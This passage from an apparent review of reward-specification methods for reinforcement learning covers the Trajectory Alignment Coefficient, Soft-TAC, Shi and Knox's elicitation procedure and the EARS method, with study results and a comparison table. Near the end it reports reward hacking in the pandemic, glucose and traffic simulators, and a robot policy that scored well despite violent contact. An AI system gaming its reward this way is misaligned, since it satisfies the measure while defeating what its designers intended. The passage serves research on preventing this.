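When the 11 practitioners who had to pick the better of two Hungry Thirsty reward functions used the coefficient, their success rate rose from 65% to 93%, and their reported workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They also took about half as long, but this difference was not statistically significant. The time excludes ranking the episodes. The researchers had produced the ranking from the task metric, but in a real project a person would have to do it.

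In the Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues gave the coefficient to six of the 11 participants. Agents trained on these participants' reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five participants' functions. Participants with the coefficient also reported 30% less workload. The groups were very small, and the coefficient hardly reduced the number of adjustments, which averaged 44 with it and 50 without.

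### Fitting the weights to comparisons

Adjusting the weights by hand remained laborious, and Soft-TAC, a method from the same researchers, automates it. The coefficient jumps when a pair of episodes switches order and is otherwise constant, so it gives a learning algorithm no indication of which small change to the weights would improve it. Soft-TAC replaces each jump with a smooth curve that levels off at both ends. A comparison that strongly contradicts the others, perhaps because the person made a mistake, lies on a flat part of the curve and has almost no influence on the weights.

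With 148 comparisons from one person, Soft-TAC found Lunar Lander weights that led to landings on the pad 70% of the time. Participants who had the coefficient did about as well, but the reward function that comes with the game reached 100%. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the researchers learned a whole reward function, without terms chosen in advance, from an average of 5,700 comparisons per person. Agents trained on the learned reward functions earned about 1,010 points, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward.

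The method worked better for adjusting a mature reward function. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it changed only one or two weights. Given 1,429 comparisons based on lap times, it raised the weight on progress from 1 to 7, which cut the average best lap from 276 to 271 seconds. Given 118 comparisons favouring aggressive driving, it reduced the collision penalty almost to zero. The agent then hit other cars and left the track more often than with the standard reward, but did not finish in a significantly better position.

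Shi and Knox propose a procedure that also helps the designer choose the reward terms. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", for example, both matter because they save time, which the reward can measure as trip duration. The designer then draws a diagram of which quantities cause which others and assigns each a measurement cost. An algorithm picks the set of quantities with the lowest total cost that accounts for every objective on the list, either directly or through its causes.

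Finally, the designer answers questions about hypothetical outcomes, and the procedure uses the answers to find the weights. Suppose the only terms are time and money, and the designer would pay $5 to save ten minutes. A minute is then worth at least 50 cents, and the next question can test a higher price. Each answer narrows the range of possible weights. If every answer halves the range, ten questions reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

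The procedure skips any question whose answer already follows from earlier ones, so the answers can't contradict each other. As a result, it can't detect a mistake, and one wrong answer permanently excludes the right weights. Shi and Knox have not yet tested the procedure on people or agents. The procedure produces a weighted sum, which can't always express a limit such as spending at most 1% of the time in lava.

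*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) describes EARS, a related method designed for projects where trial runs are expensive or dangerous and tested on simulated tasks. One language model plays the person who wants the task done, and another interviews it. Their exchange produces a few measurable terms and a plausible range for each. EARS then makes up pairs of outcomes within those ranges, such as a long strict lockdown with few infections and a milder one with more, and collects a preference between them. It chooses pairs that the remaining candidate weights would rank differently, and fits the weights to the preferences.

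The researchers used the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulators from Pan and colleagues' experiments, with two true rewards for each. In one test, a language model answered the questions after reading a description that a careful person could have written. On the first glucose reward, the reward function EARS produced had a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.85 with the true one, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote one directly from the same description. On the first traffic reward, EARS scored about zero and direct writing scored 0.27.

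In another test, EARS usually did better than direct writing when given between 1,000 and 2,000 answers based on the true reward. But the true reward could not be applied directly to imagined outcomes, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a substitute to the same 500 real episodes they later used for scoring, which may have inflated the result. No person answered any questions, and some imagined outcomes would be physically impossible, so it is unclear whether people could judge them sensibly.

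The researchers also did not train agents on the finished reward functions. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in these simulators even with some proxies that correlated positively with the true reward, so a reward function with a coefficient of 0.85 may still be unsafe to maximise.

### What each method asks of a person

| Method | What a person supplies | What the software supplies |
|---|---|---|
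| Eureka, ERA-S | A task description and a task metric | Terms and weights |
| ERA-U | A task description | Terms, weights and ratings of the videos |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Terms, comparisons of episodes, and weights found by trial and error | A score for each set of weights |
| Soft-TAC | Terms and comparisons of episodes | Weights |
| Shi and Knox | Objectives, their causes and costs, and answers about hypothetical outcomes | A choice of terms, and weights |
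| EARS | A description, or 1,000 to 2,000 answers | Terms and weights |
| Constraints | A main reward, a list of required and forbidden behaviour, detectors and thresholds | Weights |

People who compare or comment on videos can reject behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. Anyone who saw the humanoid hopping backwards would object, but few designers would have written a rule against it. However, comparisons cover only the behaviour in the examples, and an agent trained on the resulting reward may discover new behaviour.

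For the robot that scratches an itch, a written rule has the advantage because force is invisible on video but easy to measure in a simulator. An international standard for robots that work alongside people already lists limits for contact with the body. The task's reference reward includes terms for contact force, but the policy scored well anyway, perhaps because one violent moment has little effect on a sum over 1,000 steps. A limit on the average could miss it for the same reason, so the rule would have to limit force at each step. A language model that can write reward terms could probably also write code to detect violations, but none of the methods in BIRD's comparison trained agents under constraints.
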